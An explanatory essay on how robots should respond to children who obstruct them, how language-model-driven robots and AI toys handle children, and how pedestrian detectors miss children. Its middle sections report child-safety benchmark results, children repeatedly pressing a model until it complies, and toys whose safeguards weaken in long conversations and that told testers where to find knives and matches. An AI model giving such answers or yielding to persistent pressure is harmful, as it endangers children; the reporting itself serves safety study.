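Shelly can take away much of what children enjoy, but a patrol robot can take away very little. Much of the fun of blocking Robovie was seeing a big machine stop, and a patrol robot has to stop to keep the child safe. It can fall silent, keep its head still and not turn round, but a designer can only hope that this makes it dull enough for children to lose interest. Quiet anger came closest to this in the Kyoto experiment and had no measurable effect, though that robot was hardly boring, since it kept complaining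 and waving its arm.

A robot can also withdraw without going silent. Nishiwaki and colleagues mention a study of "love-withdrawal", a parenting technique in which an adult becomes cold towards a child who behaves badly. They say the technique has shown some potential against robot abuse.

None of this may help with the youngest children. Choi observed that most 2- to 4-year-olds didn't understand that hitting Shelly was wrong and carried on until their parents told them. Children that young may not connect hitting the robot with its hiding, and they may be even less likely to connect it with a lecture.

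### Getting adults to step in

A robot may be able to prompt the people around it to help, as parents can by stopping a toddler. In Tan, Vázquez and colleagues (2018), *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms*, 48 adults each sat at a table with a Cozmo, a toy robot small enough to pick up in one hand, and a young man who was working for the researchers. He made mistakes in a memory task, swore at the robot, shook it and finally knocked it over. Depending on the group, Cozmo ignored him, acted sad and then angry, or acted sad and shut down for 15 seconds.

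Most participants helped the robot, but they stayed polite to the man. Forty-five of the 48 set the robot upright again, though seven waited until he had left the room. More than half discouraged him with a remark, such as asking why he was angry, but none explicitly told him to stop, and only two came close. The children who watched an experimenter shut Robovie in a closet had mostly kept quiet too.

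Cozmo's response made no significant difference to how many people helped, but it did affect how they felt. When the robot shut down, people rated its verbal mistreatment at 6.6 out of 7, compared with 5.1 for the other two responses. They were also more distressed than when it acted sad and angry. Tan and colleagues regard shutting down as the most promising response for this reason, but people's distress helps a robot only if it leads them to act.

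Their results also suggest that anger and appeals for help may interfere with each other. Most people who didn't intervene with the emotional robot thought there was no need or that it wasn't their place, and the researchers wonder whether an angry robot looked able to defend itself. Five people, all of whom had met the emotional robot, said they stepped in partly because its noises were annoying. An angry mall robot might therefore deter some children but lead adults to think it can handle the rest without their help.

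Other robots' reactions can also prompt bystanders to defend a robot. IEEE Spectrum describes an experiment in which people were more likely to defend an abused Cozmo when other Cozmos nearby looked sad about it. This approach needs more than one robot, so it is of little use to a mall with a single patrol robot.

None of these people were dealing with a child. Telling off a stranger's six-year-old may be easier than confronting an adult who is swearing, or harder if the child's father is nearby. The help people gave also wouldn't work with much heavier robots. Anyone can stand a toy back on its wheels, but a passer-by who tried to lift a 136-kilogram security robot could have it fall on them.

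*Can Robots Be Bullied?* (Sanoubari, Young and colleagues, 2021) found that most people considered bullying a robot wrong, but were also less willing to intervene than when the victim was a person. Even when the victim is a child, bystanders often don't step in. Tan and colleagues cite research in which peers spontaneously intervened in 20% to 25% of bullying episodes between children, and other research in which such interventions stopped a little over half of the bullying. If both figures held in the same playground, other children would stop about one episode in eight.

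The motives in the Cozmo experiment suggest that a robot can get help from some people without appearing hurt. Eighteen people felt sorry for the robot, but 14 wanted it to work, and nine didn't want anyone to break it. A robot could simply and truthfully tell a nearby adult that it is stuck and ask for help getting past, without frightening anybody.

### Signs, and threats to call someone

A sign costs almost nothing and works before any trouble begins. In *How Can Signs on Public Robots Prevent Robot Bullying* (Pollmann, Layer and colleagues, 2026), people looked at a cleaning robot in virtual reality with one of three kinds of sticker. One alluded to surveillance, one told people to keep away and one appealed to their feelings. All three led people to say they would be inclined not to bully the robot. The emotional sticker held their gaze most and made the robot seem most human, while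 they took in the surveillance sticker fastest.

*Preventing Exploration*, by Layer and Pollmann, gives the wording of two of the signs. It is part of a collection of design advice from the Fraunhofer institute in Germany where both work. "I am under surveillance" suits people who are only walking past, and "Please keep your distance. I am working!" is the best at keeping people away. Layer and Pollmann warn that the emotional sign can draw people towards the robot, and that claiming surveillance where there is none may be illegal.

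Participants reported what they intended to do in a simulated scene, and people nearly always intend to behave well. The study also wasn't about children. A four-year-old can't read the sign, and an eight-year-old who can read it may want to find out who is watching. The emotional sign looks like the worst choice near children because it would attract those who like robots, and even a child hugging the robot would delay its patrol.

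The same group has tested what a robot should say after someone hits it. In Layer and Pollmann's *Reaction to physical assault*, warning that vandalism can have legal consequences worked about as well as saying "I don't like being damaged." For repeated attacks, *Reaction to vandalism*, also by Layer and Pollmann, recommends that the robot announce that it will contact its control centre and show the connection on a screen. This worked significantly better than the alternatives tested.

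Legal consequences won't deter a six-year-old, but an adult on the robot's screen might. In Osaka, children abused the robot much less often when a parent was there, and a call to the control centre can bring in an adult when none is around. The call has to be real, because children who test a robot's sensors for fun will certainly test whether anyone answers, and a bluff would fail the second time. If someone does answer and speaks through the robot, the children are then dealing with a person. Nobody seems to have tried this with children, though many companies that run robots in public already have staff watching remotely.

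### Can a robot seem more authoritative?

Chang, Rea and colleagues, in *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots*, tried to give a robot authority through its behaviour alone, without a uniform or a loud voice. They started from the tricks researchers use to make a robot seem autonomous when a hidden person controls it. Eleven researchers said they keep the robot's conversation simple, its pauses regular, its movement steady and its senses limited. Chang and colleagues instead had their robot chat freely, pause for anything between half a second and five seconds, adjust its path as it moved, and comment on things happening behind it. They hoped people would think the robot was very clever or suspect that a person was involved.

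They showed 942 people in Taiwan videos of either this robot or a plain one guiding a visitor round a museum. The viewers then imagined the robot asking them to fill in a questionnaire, walk with it to its charger, donate 1,000 yen and listen to an advertisement. On average, viewers agreed to 3.53 of the four requests with the new behaviour and 3.42 without it (p = .047), or about one extra "yes" for every nine people.

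Oddly, they also felt slightly *less* authority from the robot that they obeyed more. The answers to the individual requests may explain this.

| Request | Plain robot | "Authoritative" robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fill in a questionnaire | 99% | 99% |
| Walk to the charger | 67% | 70% |
| Donate 1,000 yen | 97% | 99% |
| Listen to an advertisement | 92% | 99% |

(These percentages come from the published counts, which add up to slightly higher averages than 3.53 and 3.42, but the gap between the two robots is about the same.)

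More than half of the gap comes from the advertisement. People who had just watched a robot hold an interesting conversation were more willing to listen to it talk. Chang and colleagues suggest that the better conversation, rather than authority, may have made people comply.

Agreeing to a request in a video is also very different from giving up a game. Almost all the viewers were adults, and their only reason to refuse was that agreeing meant watching a slightly longer clip. The children in Osaka were being asked to stop something they enjoyed. The new behaviour may also attract more children if it makes a robot better company.

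Children seem to care about a robot's role. *Who's the Boss?* (Pu, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) found that children accepted that a robot teacher should act independently, treated a robot classmate as an equal, and expected a robot they were mentoring to defer to them. Children might therefore respond better to a patrol robot if an adult introduced it to their school class as a kind of guard. But the role alone is unlikely to be enough. In the anger experiment, two children compared the robot without anger to a police officer, one of them to "a regular, friendly policeman", yet children blocked that version most often.

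Chang and colleagues describe another study, in which a robot patrolled and monitored a food stand. The robot discouraged people from taking food, but less well than a person who just sat there quietly.

### May a robot frighten a child?

Only one of these responses has reduced obstruction by children who had not been warned of a penalty. It involves shouting at the children, and Nishiwaki and colleagues give arguments for and against doing so.

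In favour of letting a robot show anger, they argue that preventing serious abuse may be very important. Letting children mistreat a robot could make them less sensitive to the mistreatment of people, especially in a school that already has a bullying problem. A limited display of anger might be acceptable there if the parents and teachers agreed to it. They also point out that nobody blames a dog for getting angry when someone keeps poking it, and that designers already give robots other artificial emotions. Abuse in public can also upset bystanders and interrupt useful work, so it can be wrong even if the robot feels nothing.

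One could object that a robot should never scare anyone, even if that is the best way to stop abuse, and that adults should teach children to treat robots properly, as they teach them not to mistreat animals. A robot designed to change a child's moral behaviour also raises the questions of who decided how it should do so and who is responsible if the child is badly frightened. Nishiwaki and colleagues don't take a side, but call for more debate.

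The comparison with the dog is weaker than it looks. A dog's growl is useful to a child because it warns of a bite. Robovie's display of fury did not warn of any harm, so a child who learns to laugh at it learns nothing useful about dogs.

The most important argument for letting a robot frighten a child who abuses it is the claim that tolerating abuse teaches cruelty, because the fright would then be partly for the child's own good. The evidence for this claim is indirect. Nishiwaki and colleagues cite other writers who think such an effect is possible, but their own experiment measured only what children did to the robot. They also mention Albert Bandura's experiments of the early 1960s, in which children copied adults they had seen attacking an inflatable doll, but those experiments don't show that a child who hits a doll goes on to hit people. The escalation study in the mall has the same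 limit, since it tracked how children moved from one kind of robot abuse to the next and not how they later treated other children.

To test the claim, researchers would have to follow children who had been allowed to mistreat a robot and compare them with similar children who hadn't. Choi believes a more hopeful version of the claim, that children who learn to be gentle with Shelly also learn to be gentle with other robots, but he told IEEE Spectrum that his team hadn't specifically verified this.

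Even if children do carry over what they learn from robots to people, they would also learn from how the robot behaves. A robot that flies into a rage when someone is in its way shows a seven-year-old how to get people to move, which is a bad lesson, especially in a school with a bullying problem. If children don't carry such lessons over, the robot's bad example does no harm, but neither does their kicking it, so the argument for frightening them fails. The claim favours an angry robot only if children learn from what they do to it and not from what it does to them. Bandura's experiments, in which children learnt by watching, suggest otherwise.

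The remaining concerns are the robot's work and its repair bill. In the experiment, nine of the 23 children called the furious robot scary. Each child blocked it 1.7 fewer times on average, but this didn't clearly save time. Some of the nine may have enjoyed the fright, and one child said the furious robot had been the most thrilling. But a mall also has toddlers within earshot who haven't bothered the robot, and saving a patrol robot a few minutes isn't worth frightening them.

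A sudden, loud command is justified when a child is in danger. If a girl is climbing a robot that could tip over onto her, the robot can shout "Get down!" as a parent would shout at a child by the kerb, and it doesn't need to sound angry. A designer can fairly easily separate this case from one where a child is only in the way. Tilt and load sensors can trigger a loud warning when the robot is at risk of falling, while a timer that only measures how long someone has been in the way should never trigger anything louder than a request.

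Correcting a child is less of a problem than frightening one, because shop staff do it every day and parents mostly accept it. A robot is worse at it because it can't tell who started the trouble. In the Kyoto experiment, an adult asked children to block the robot, and in the scolding sessions the robot then lectured them about bullying. A real robot would make a similar mistake if it scolded a girl whose brother had pushed her into its path, and she would have nobody to explain this to. It is fairer for the robot to describe its own situation ("I can't get past") than the child's character, and to leave scolding to an adult who can listen to the child's answer.

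## What changes when a language model runs the robot?

Robovie's requests in Osaka came from a script. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, can give a new reply each time and choose what the robot does next. VLM-VPI used one to judge whether a pedestrian would give way. A robot that takes spoken requests raises a different problem, because a child can try to persuade it to do things it shouldn't.

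A typical design has three steps:

1. Speech recognition software turns sound into text.
2. The language model receives the text, often with camera images, and produces words, an action or both. It also has standing instructions from the developer, called a system prompt.
3. Separate controllers turn the action into movements of the wheels or joints.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's layered approach, in which the model reasons about safety before it acts and lower-level systems take over for tasks such as avoiding collisions.

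A child can cause any of these steps to fail. The software may get the words wrong, the model may accept a request it should reject, and the controllers may carry out a sensible action after the child has run somewhere else.

### Turning a child's speech into text

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate:

*word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words spoken*

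The rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors.

| Recording | Adults | Children |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading aloud | – | 9% |
| Preschool, ages 3 to 5 | 12% | 18% |
| American homes | 30–37% | 21–111%, worse for younger children |
| Arabic-speaking children | – | 66% |

The figure for reading aloud comes from *Improving Child Speech Recognition and Reading Mistake Detection by Using Prompts* (2025), and the preschool and home figures come from *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025). The Arabic figure, from *Arabic Little STT* (2025), is for the best of eight versions of Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser. Speech recognition worked better for some children at home than for the adults, perhaps because the microphone was in a camera on the child's head and so was closest to the child. A mall robot's microphone may be metres from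 the child, with music playing.

Suppose a girl tells a robot, "Don't chase my brother." If the robot misses only the word "don't," the meaning is reversed. If it has an 18% chance of getting each word wrong, it gets all four right only 45% of the time, compared with 60% at the adult rate of 12%.

Speech recognition systems seem especially prone to missing words when children speak. In *Deep Learning Techniques for Phoneme Recognition in Italian Children's Speech* (2026), a model trained only on adult speech dropped 17.7% of the individual speech sounds, and such models often failed to detect that a child was speaking. Whisper can also produce words from parts of a recording where nobody speaks. A robot could therefore miss a child's "stop" or act on an order that nobody gave.

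Designers can allow for both errors by making the robot easy to stop and hard to start. Any loud shout nearby could stop it, but a spoken request alone should never set it moving towards somebody.

Some children would still be at a disadvantage. *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) found higher error rates for children with more severe autism-related behaviour, both among those aged up to 8 and among older children. A robot that gives directions only to people it can understand will serve these children worst.

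### What the model says to a child

In *Safe-Child-LLM*, Jiao, Murali and colleagues (2025) sent eight language models 200 risky prompts, half for ages 7 to 12 and half for ages 13 to 17. Human reviewers judged 95% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's replies and 94.5% of GPT-4o's to be safe, compared with 74.2% for Vicuna-7B and 71.5% for Mistral-7B, two small open models.

A 95% rate of safe replies is less reassuring when a child can keep asking. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting an unsafe reply, a child who tried ten times would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one. Real attempts aren't independent. The risk could be lower than 40% if the model refuses the same request every time, but it could also be higher, because long conversations seem to weaken models' safeguards.

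In *MinorBench*, Khoo, Chua and Shong (2025) of Singapore's Government Technology Agency tested how much the system prompt affects whether models refuse unsuitable questions. They wrote 299 questions that a child might ask but a chatbot for children shouldn't answer. About 50 were about dangerous acts, such as recharging a phone in a microwave. They put the questions to six models under four system prompts. The table shows the average share of questions the models refused.

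| System prompt | All questions | Dangerous acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teaching assistant for children | 10% | 7% |
| Maths helper for 12-year-olds | 45% | 33% |
| The same, and answer nothing irrelevant | 79% | 69% |
| The same, and keep replies safe for a 12-year-old | 63% | 50% |

Telling the models that they were talking to children had little effect. Telling them to stick to maths worked best, and a similar restriction would make sense for a robot with one job. But a model that refuses to discuss microwaving a phone because the topic isn't maths hasn't detected the danger.

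Oddly, all six models refused less often when the prompt also told them to keep their replies safe. The scoring may partly explain this, because it counted a reply as unsafe if it engaged with the question. A model that explained why a phone would catch fire in a microwave could be marked unsafe, although a child would learn more from that explanation than from a refusal.

The models in both tests are now old. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tested 13 models, most of them newer, including GPT-5-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each answered 500 questions typical of children aged 7 to 11, and another model scored the replies from 1 to 5 on qualities such as safety, simple language and support. The models averaged between 2.74 and 3.31 when nothing indicated that a child was asking. When the system prompt gave the child's age, every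 model scored above 3.8, and the best scored 4.98.

Some of that rise was almost guaranteed, because the scoring rewards language suited to a child, and a model can't aim for that without information about who is asking. Still, a robot has an advantage over a chatbot here, because its camera can show, for example, that the speaker is 1.2 metres tall, and its software can pass that to the model.

Models can also give children poor advice about which adult to turn to. Arif and colleagues examined 65 replies to children whose parent or relative might be harming them. About a quarter recommended turning to a parent or family member without making sure that person was safe. A robot that always sends a worried child to the nearest parent would make the same mistake.

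Recent models have also done poorly in other tests. Herlin reports in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* that the average model failed in nearly half of the scenarios in KORA, a benchmark with 25 categories of risk. KORA's *We evaluated the AI apps kids use* acknowledges that another AI simulates the children and that the conversations are short, so the failure rate with real children could be higher or lower.

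Small models are a concern for robots in particular, because a company may want the model to run inside the machine. This keeps children's voices off the internet and lets the robot work when the connection drops. But in Cohere Labs Community's *Talking to a 4-Year-Old*, a benchmark in 23 languages, a small model passed only 14% of the items, while the best larger model passed 38%. The small model sometimes repeated itself or answered in the wrong language.

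Xing, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *SproutBench*, also found the smallest of 47 models among the weakest. But the highest score, 4.61 out of 5, went to a fairly small model, Llama 2 7B. These scores may be unreliable, because the paper gives two different accounts of who did the scoring and its prompt counts don't add up. *SproutBench* is one of the few tests to include prompts for children under 7, the age group of many talking toys.

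### Tests of talking toys

Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four AI toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report by the American consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, but could fully test only three. One was Miko 3, a small wheeled robot sold for ages 5 to 10. When the testers set the child's age to 5, it told them that matches might be in a kitchen drawer or near the fireplace. Kumma, a talking teddy bear, told them where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags.

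Kumma was running GPT-4o, one of the two safest models in Safe-Child-LLM. The two results are compatible because the tests used different kinds of prompts. Many of the prompts in Safe-Child-LLM are plainly requests for help with something wrong, but "Where can I find knives?" is an ordinary question from an adult who is cooking and becomes dangerous only when a four-year-old asks it.

Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews children's media, tested Miko 3 and two other toys, Grem and Bondu. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated 27% of the toys' outputs unsuitable for children. The toys also had trouble recognising speech and switched on when they shouldn't have.

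In a survey of parents whose children used AI toys, only 4% reported that the toy had said something inappropriate. Common Sense Media concludes that the real rate is much higher, but it is comparing this share of families with a share of the toys' replies, many of them to researchers' questions about sensitive topics. Still, the 4% is probably too low, because a third of the parents didn't know whether their child's toy had said anything like that.

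The consumer group tested seven toys in 2026. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), a stuffed panda gave testers a ten-point list of places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. A plastic bunny for children as young as 3 gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running. Both toys' safeguards became less reliable as the conversation went on.

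Kumma had improved and now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Its maker had suspended sales after the 2025 test, and the improvement shows that a company can fix at least some of these problems within a year if it has a reason to. *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026) reports that Amazon removed many AI toys in early December 2026 and announced stricter checks, which gave other companies a reason too.

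Ending a conversation in public can provoke people. One visitor to the British church insulted the robotic head for doing so. But a teacher interviewed by Khoo and colleagues had noticed that pupils who prank a chatbot soon get bored. If children also get bored of pranking robots, a dull reply may work better than a clever one.

### Does the model notice a physical hazard?

A household robot with an arm could fetch matches for a child, while a toy can only say where they are. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests whether a model can recognise this sort of danger. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes building part of the test from the records of about 100 American emergency departments, which cover roughly 500,000 injuries a year.

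A language model turned the injury reports into situations, each with actions that would make an injury more or less likely. Some questions are written from the viewpoint of a bystander who could prevent the accident, and a robot is often in that position. The researchers also had a model make questions harder by adding a detail that reverses the right answer. For example, putting a mug of tea on a low table is fine until a one-year-old starts pulling herself up by the edge.

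*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) describes the second version, which adds questions about images and videos. Some questions are about how severe the most likely injury is before and after a particular action. This comparison is useful because a robot has to judge whether its next action will make things worse.

The videos matter because they also test whether the model notices the child. In a written question, the model reads that a one-year-old is at the table and only has to realise that hot tea is dangerous to her. A real robot has to notice her first, and she may be behind a chair. But an AI video generator made the videos, so the children in them may not move realistically.

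Hospital reports also have gaps, because they only describe accidents that have already happened, and presumably hardly any of those involved a child climbing on a mall robot. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) is more relevant to robots because it tests whether models that process images can detect a household robot's own unsafe actions.

A good overall score could also hide poor judgement about children. The hospital records include demographic information, so a developer could score injuries to children under ten separately, and should do so before selling a robot to families.

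MinorBench gives some idea of how models handle children's own plans, though only in text. Khoo and colleagues found that the models struggled with unusual ideas, such as having a dog pull a child on a skateboard or working out how many helium balloons a child should tie to themselves. They suspect the models had learned about common dangers but couldn't generalise to new ones. Today's models may do better, but children will keep coming up with new ideas.

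### "Chase Leo!"

Suppose an eight-year-old boy shouts "Chase Leo!" at a delivery robot. Leo, who is six, is already running along the pavement.

The robot first has to work out who spoke. It can use several microphones to estimate the direction of a voice, but three boys standing together are hard to tell apart. Even if it uses the camera to estimate their heights, it still can't tell whether the boy who spoke thought of what he said himself or an older brother told him to say it.

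Next, the robot has to decide whether this is a game. Leo may be delighted, or he may be running from boys who pick on him every day, and a six-year-old screams in both cases. If Leo had shouted "Chase me!", that would be better evidence than anything the older boy says.

But a game can still be dangerous. A child being chased looks back at the robot instead of the road, and Leo could be in the road within a second. The robot should therefore refuse even if there is no doubt that everyone is having fun.

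The company has the authority to decide where the robot goes, and a customer is waiting for the delivery. Leo's mother has authority over Leo, but she can't redirect the robot. The eight-year-old can't redirect it either, but he and Leo should both be able to stop it.

It makes more sense to base permission on the request than on the speaker's age. Anyone can ask the robot to stop, back away or call for help, so there is no need to identify who shouted. Only the company can send it somewhere new. If the robot wrongly obeys a "stop", it loses a few seconds, but if it wrongly obeys a "chase", Leo may end up in the road.

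At home, by contrast, parents can share some of their authority over the robot with children. They might let an eight-year-old ask it to fetch a ball but not a knife, or to play chase in a fenced garden at walking pace. The robot would then need to identify which child is speaking, and it recognises children's voices less accurately than adults'.

### A fixed rule or the model's judgement?

The simplest policy for the delivery robot is a fixed rule to stop near children and take no orders from them. The alternative is to let the language model judge each case.

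| Situation | Fixed rule | Model's judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A boy orders a chase | The robot refuses every time | It probably refuses, but he can keep trying |
| A girl shouts that her foot is under the wheel | It stays on her foot | It can roll back or call for help |
| A lost six-year-old asks for her mother | It ignores her | It can call a member of staff |
| Children block its way | It waits | It waits, but can ask an adult for help |
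| The sensors miss a child | It drives on | It drives on |

The fixed rule refuses more reliably than a language model. If 100 robots each got ten orders a day to chase somebody, and the model refused 95% of them, the robots would still start 50 chases a day. With the fixed rule, they would start none, as long as they recognised that a child was speaking.

Its weakness is that it treats everything a child says as an order. The girl with her foot under the wheel is telling the robot something its sensors may have missed. A robot that ignores her is more dangerous than one that is sometimes fooled into backing up.

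A designer can get most of both benefits by giving the model a short menu of actions. For a delivery robot, the actions might be to carry on, wait, back away slowly or call an operator. The model chooses from the menu and decides what to say, so it can help the girl, but it can't chase Leo because the menu has no action for that. The actions have to be fairly broad, because if the menu included "go forward one metre", the boy could send the robot after Leo one metre at a time.

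Choosing from a short list of actions suits a robot with one job. A household robot that cooks and tidies needs far too many actions for a short list, so safety depends more on whether the model detects a toddler beside the table.

Whether the robot follows a fixed rule about children or relies on the model's judgement, its controllers need a hard limit on speed and force that the model can't raise. A fixed rule works only if the robot detects the child, and the model's judgement can be wrong or late. If the model took one second to respond, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s would travel 1.5 metres in that time, compared with 0.5 metres at 0.5 m/s.

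The limit should apply near anyone, so that it doesn't depend on an estimate of age, and it shouldn't depend entirely on detecting people. In places where children are common, the robot needs a low top speed even when the pavement looks empty, and a force limit that works by touch. The force limit has to be low enough for a child, so the figures used for adults in factories are too high. The model can still signal the controllers to go slower, for instance when it recognises a school.

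Even a slow, gentle robot could follow a child until he ran into the road, or tell him where to find the matches. Limiting the robot's speed and force makes a collision less harmful, but it still needs a fixed menu of actions or a model that keeps it from helping a child do something dangerous.

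## How can training cover behaviour that the data hardly contains?

A hard speed limit protects children the software fails to detect, but a car limited to walking pace is of little use. A faster car has to detect children and predict what they will do, and it learns to do both from recordings that contain few children.

The first gap is in detecting children. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) compared how often 33 detection methods missed children and adults in a standard set of street photographs. The 24 best methods all missed children more often than adults, 1.4 times as often on average. However, only about 40 of the 589 people in the photographs were children, and the photographs weren't taken from cars.

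Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight more detectors on four sets of images taken from vehicles. They counted only people at least 50 pixels tall and hardly hidden, who are easier to detect.

| Share of people missed | Adults | Children |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of eight detectors | 24% | 44% |
| By day | 19% | 41% |
| By night | 38% | 63% |
| Best detector for adults | 5% | 27% |
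| Worst detector for adults | 45% | 61% |

The images contained 19,524 labelled adults and 591 children. Judging by the published percentages, only 71 of the children appeared at night, so the night figure for children is rough.

The detector that was best at finding adults missed children five times as often as adults, while the worst missed children only 1.4 times as often. But the best one missed fewer than half as many children as the worst. A company choosing a detector should therefore compare how often each one misses children, because the ratio between child and adult miss rates can make a worse detector look fairer.

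### Newer detectors

These detectors are now several years old, and tests of newer ones rarely give a separate miss rate for children. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors, including three versions of the more recent YOLOv12, on almost 195,000 pedestrians in European cities. They measured the effects of posture and hidden body parts but didn't compare age groups.

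Hiding a hip, knee or ankle raised the miss rate by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 12 points for an upper-body joint and 5 for part of the head. A car bonnet 90 centimetres high hides an adult's legs but hides a six-year-old up to the shoulders.

The detectors also missed people more often when their legs were together (by 7 points) and when they were side-on rather than facing away (by 6). A child who stands at the kerb looking across the road is harder to detect for both reasons. Once she runs, her legs are apart and she is easier to detect, but by then the car has less time to brake.

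In *No Pedestrian Left Behind*, Gamal Aly and ElAarag (2026) trained five detectors on images labelled for children, elderly people and people with disabilities, for use in a traffic light that gives these groups longer to cross. Working from single images, their best detector, also a YOLOv12, missed 26% of the people in these groups. They don't give a figure for children alone.

A camera takes many images a second, so a car gets more than one chance to detect a child. These chances aren't independent, because whatever hid the child in one image is usually still hiding her a thirtieth of a second later. If they were independent, a detector with a 26% miss rate would miss the same child ten times in a row only once in about 700,000 encounters. Miss rates per image therefore can't show how often a car fails to detect a child in time. It would be more useful to know how far away the car was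 when it first detected each child.

### Too small or too rare?

Children may be hard to detect because they look small or because the software was trained on so few examples of them. A better camera would help with the first problem, and more training examples would help with the second.

A person's height in an image is roughly proportional to their real height divided by their distance from the camera. A 1.15-metre child 20 metres away looks about as tall as a 1.75-metre adult 30 metres away. If only apparent size affected detection, a detector would miss the two equally often.

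Li and colleagues suspect that size is the main cause, because children and undetected people both tended to look small in their images. But they didn't compare children with adults who looked equally tall, so their results can't separate the effect of size from the effect of being a child. Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated their analysis without the smaller figures, and the effects of posture and hidden joints hardly changed. This shows that size isn't the only factor, but it doesn't show how much size matters for children.

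Brandão's results hint that the training data matters too. Six methods trained on a combination of two datasets missed children 1.7 times as often as adults. For 21 methods trained on just one of the datasets, the ratio was 1.2. The methods also differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence.

In *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*, Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023) scored detectors on each type of road user by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses people or raises false alarms. Their revised results include detectors from 2026. Their best system, which combines cameras with a laser scanner, scored 89 for adults and 32 for children.

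| Average precision | Within 30 m | Beyond 30 m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adults | 90 | 64 |
| Children | 37 | 1.5 |

The score for adults more than 30 metres away was much higher than the score for children at 15 metres, even though the adults mostly look smaller at that distance, so size alone can't explain the difference.

However, a low average precision doesn't necessarily mean that the system missed the children, because the score also depends on telling children from adults. Adults are so common that even a small share of them mislabelled as children can outnumber the actual children. When Ma and colleagues ignored these errors, the score for children rose from 32 to 45. Their system also tended to confuse rare types of pedestrian with ordinary adults. A car that mistakes a child for an adult can still brake, which is far better than failing to detect her, but it won't give her any extra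 room.

More data and better detectors both seem to help. Adding images from outside the main dataset raised the average score for the rarest classes, which include children, from 17 to 24. Replacing an older camera detector with a better one raised the score for children from 17 to 32. Researchers could test the effect of extra data directly by matching children and adults by their height in the image, adding more children to the training data, and measuring how much of the gap in miss rates closes.

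### Behaviour is harder to check

The second gap is in prediction. A developer can't measure how well a model predicts children's behaviour without knowing which of the recorded people are children. According to Ma and colleagues, Waymo's dataset and KITTI, another widely used one, label only three common classes of road user. But nuScenes labels children separately, so Pu and colleagues go too far in saying that the major driving datasets lack age labels.

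Gamal Aly and ElAarag say that PIE and JAAD, two datasets made for studying pedestrians, have no labels for children, but *Sparse Pedestrian Character Learning for Trajectory Prediction* (2023) used age labels from both. On PIE, adding a person's age to the model's input reduced one measure of average error more than adding their gender, gestures, actions or whether they were looking. On JAAD, adding actions helped most. Age therefore seems somewhat useful for prediction, but these averages don't show whether the predictions for children improved.

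Researchers could roughly check how well a model predicts children's movements without adding new labels. Many driving datasets put a three-dimensional box around each person, which gives their height, so researchers could report the model's error on people under 1.4 metres. Some of these would be seated wheelchair users or crouching adults, but the result would still be more informative than an average over everyone.

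Even good labels wouldn't supply the missing behaviour. The nuScenes dataset has fewer than 5,000 labelled boxes around children, and one child can account for many of them. If each child stayed in view for 10 seconds, at two labelled frames a second, 5,000 boxes would represent only 250 children, hardly any of whom would have run into the road.

Simulations can have the same gap. In 10,000 simulated crossings by general adults, elderly people and wheelchair users, Gamal Aly and ElAarag's traffic light cut the share of people stranded in the road from 9.1% to 2.6%. The system is also meant to protect children, but none of the simulated pedestrians was a child, and everyone crossed legally.

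### What Cruise's documents said

In November 2023 The Intercept reported on internal documents from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. Cruise acknowledged in them that its cars had encountered few small road users, so it had little data for estimating the risk to them. It also lacked scenarios in which a child suddenly breaks away from an adult. One safety assessment warned that the cars might not take extra care around children, as Gizmodo's *Cruise Knew Its Robotaxis Struggled to Detect Children* (2023) also reports.

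In one test drive, a car detected a child-sized dummy and still hit it at 28 mph, according to The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children*. The failure came after detection, in predicting the dummy's position, planning around it or controlling the car, so a better detector would not have prevented the collision. A company that measured only its detector's miss rate would have recorded this test as a successful detection.

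Cruise replied that it gave children the highest safety priority and that its cars had never hit a child on the road. It said it had estimated the risk at one potential collision with a child every 300 million miles and had since reduced that risk.

The documents reached the public through a news report, so they may leave out later fixes. And a safety team should write down what its data lacks. But if Cruise had too few encounters with children to measure the risk to them, it had little basis for deciding that the cars needed no extra caution. Slowing down near children would have reduced the risk while Cruise collected more data.

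### How an average hides children

Children are such a small share of most test sets that they barely affect the overall score. In the images that Li and colleagues used, children were 2.9% of the labelled people. With the average miss rates for each group, the overall miss rate is

*97.1% × 23.75% + 2.9% × 43.89% = 24.3%*

If the detectors had missed every child, this would have risen only to 26%. A developer who looked only at the overall score could mistake a detector that never finds children for one that is slightly worse than average.

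The standard nuScenes test has this problem even though the dataset labels children. The test merges them with adults, police officers and construction workers into one "pedestrian" class, and adults dominate the score.

A report by age group should give at least the miss rate, the prediction error and the number of collisions or near misses for children, with the number of children behind each figure. For example, one detector missed 24 of the 71 children at night, or 34%, but with so few children the true rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 45%. The report should also separate children in clear view from those partly hidden, and those walking from those running. Otherwise, good results on many calm children holding a parent's hand can hide failures on the few who dart out. Pu and colleagues tested equal numbers of simulated children, adults and seniors, so such reporting is practical.

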